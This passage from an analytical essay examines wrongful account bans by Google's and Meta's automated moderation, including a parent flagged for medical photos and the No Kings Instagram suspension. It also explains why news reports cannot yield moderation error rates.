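An explanation of the model would probably not have changed the reviewers' decision. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found the flag understandable because the photographs were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. A heat map would have highlighted what the reviewers were already looking at, and might have made them more confident. It could not have shown that a worried parent had taken the pictures to document an infection.

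A father in Houston lost his Google account in almost the same way. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but Google did not restore his account either.

Missing context therefore explains the original decisions better than the failed appeals. By his last appeal, the San Francisco father had given Google his account of the infection and the police report. Google may have doubted them, given more weight to the video, or applied rules stricter than criminal law. Its reviewers also have reason to be cautious about dismissing a flag, because a mistake could leave a child in danger. The company said it stood by its decisions.

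Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, later promised that users appealing Google's decisions would be able to submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it, and that users can appeal twice. But Google already used human review in 2021, and a police report was not enough then. More documents will help only if reviewers are allowed to act on them and know how much weight to give them.

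### Sorting the failures by cause

Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, has called Meta's account bans "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). The two problems have different remedies, since Meta could tell a user which photo led to a ban even if nobody understood why the network gave that photo a high score.

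| What was missing | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | Bans for child exploitation that named no post | Identifying the material or activity |
| Access to the evidence | Threats that nobody reviewed | Sending threat reports to a person quickly, with the posts attached |
| Context | Photographs of a child's infection | Medical messages and the user's own account |
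| Authority to correct the cause | A cartoon that stayed in the bank after 210 successful appeals | Letting reviewers suspend a bank entry |
| Sound judgement of the rule | The cartoon appeal that failed under a different rule | A second, independent review |

A case can belong in more than one row. The table leaves out time because none of the four cases proves that a rushed reviewer made the mistake, though there are hints of it. A woman told ABC7 News that Meta rejected her appeal in less than a minute (*7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*). Snapchat's moderators needed about 18 seconds for a short text, so a minute might be enough to judge one post but hardly a whole account. Either software rejected the appeal or a person gave it very little attention.

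Meta's suspension of the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account in October 2026 is a better candidate for a failure of explanation. The coalition organises protests against President Trump, and the suspension came on a day of nationwide demonstrations. Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that a day later he instead blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot activity.

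The first explanation was plausible but evidently wrong. A reviewer who relied on it would have searched the account's posts and comments for a cause that was not there. With the correct explanation, the reviewer would have checked the access logs and perhaps asked whether fast reading alone justifies a suspension.

Even so, an automated review restored the account after about an hour without a person having to understand the signal, though the organisers waited longer for full access. A different automated check can evidently correct a mistake, although the Oversight Board objects to appeals that run the same inputs through the same process. The Board also said the account should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives some accounts extra review, and that this would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content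 linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The programme might protect a prominent campaign, but it would not help ordinary users such as a teenager with a dog-training account.

### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The BBC reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in connection with sexualised comments and images of children. If 500 of those removals were wrong and every affected user contacted the BBC, the error rate would be about 0.08%. If only one in a hundred affected users contacted the BBC, the same 500 complaints would imply 50,000 wrongful removals and an error rate of about 8%. The actual complaints also include other kinds of ban and perhaps some that were justified.

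Journalists also choose cases that look like mistakes and rarely report bans that turn out to be correct. A complete list of outcomes would be more useful than a few reversals. In 2025 a San Francisco television station sent Meta about 70 account names, but ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* reports that the station never learned how many Meta had restored. Even complete outcomes for those accounts would not have come from a random sample of banned accounts.

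Jasper reports that Google suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022 over material that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse. About 90% of the images Google reported matched ones already known, so cases like those of the two fathers, which began when a model flagged a new photograph, come from a small part of the total. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, about 270 of the 270,000 suspensions would have been wrong.

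Reviewers' successes are even harder to see. When a moderator dismisses a flag on a bath-time photo before the platform acts, the parent never finds out. Newspapers report the cases in which every check failed, and those cases cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes the same reviewers caught. The number of unreviewed threats is also unknown, and the Board learned of the two threats against the journalist only after she had used her contacts at Meta.

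To estimate these rates, a platform would need independent reviewers to judge random samples of banned accounts, dismissed flags and unflagged accounts, using all the relevant evidence. The Board's reporting principles would not produce such an estimate, because they cover how many accounts a platform disabled but not how many it disabled by mistake.
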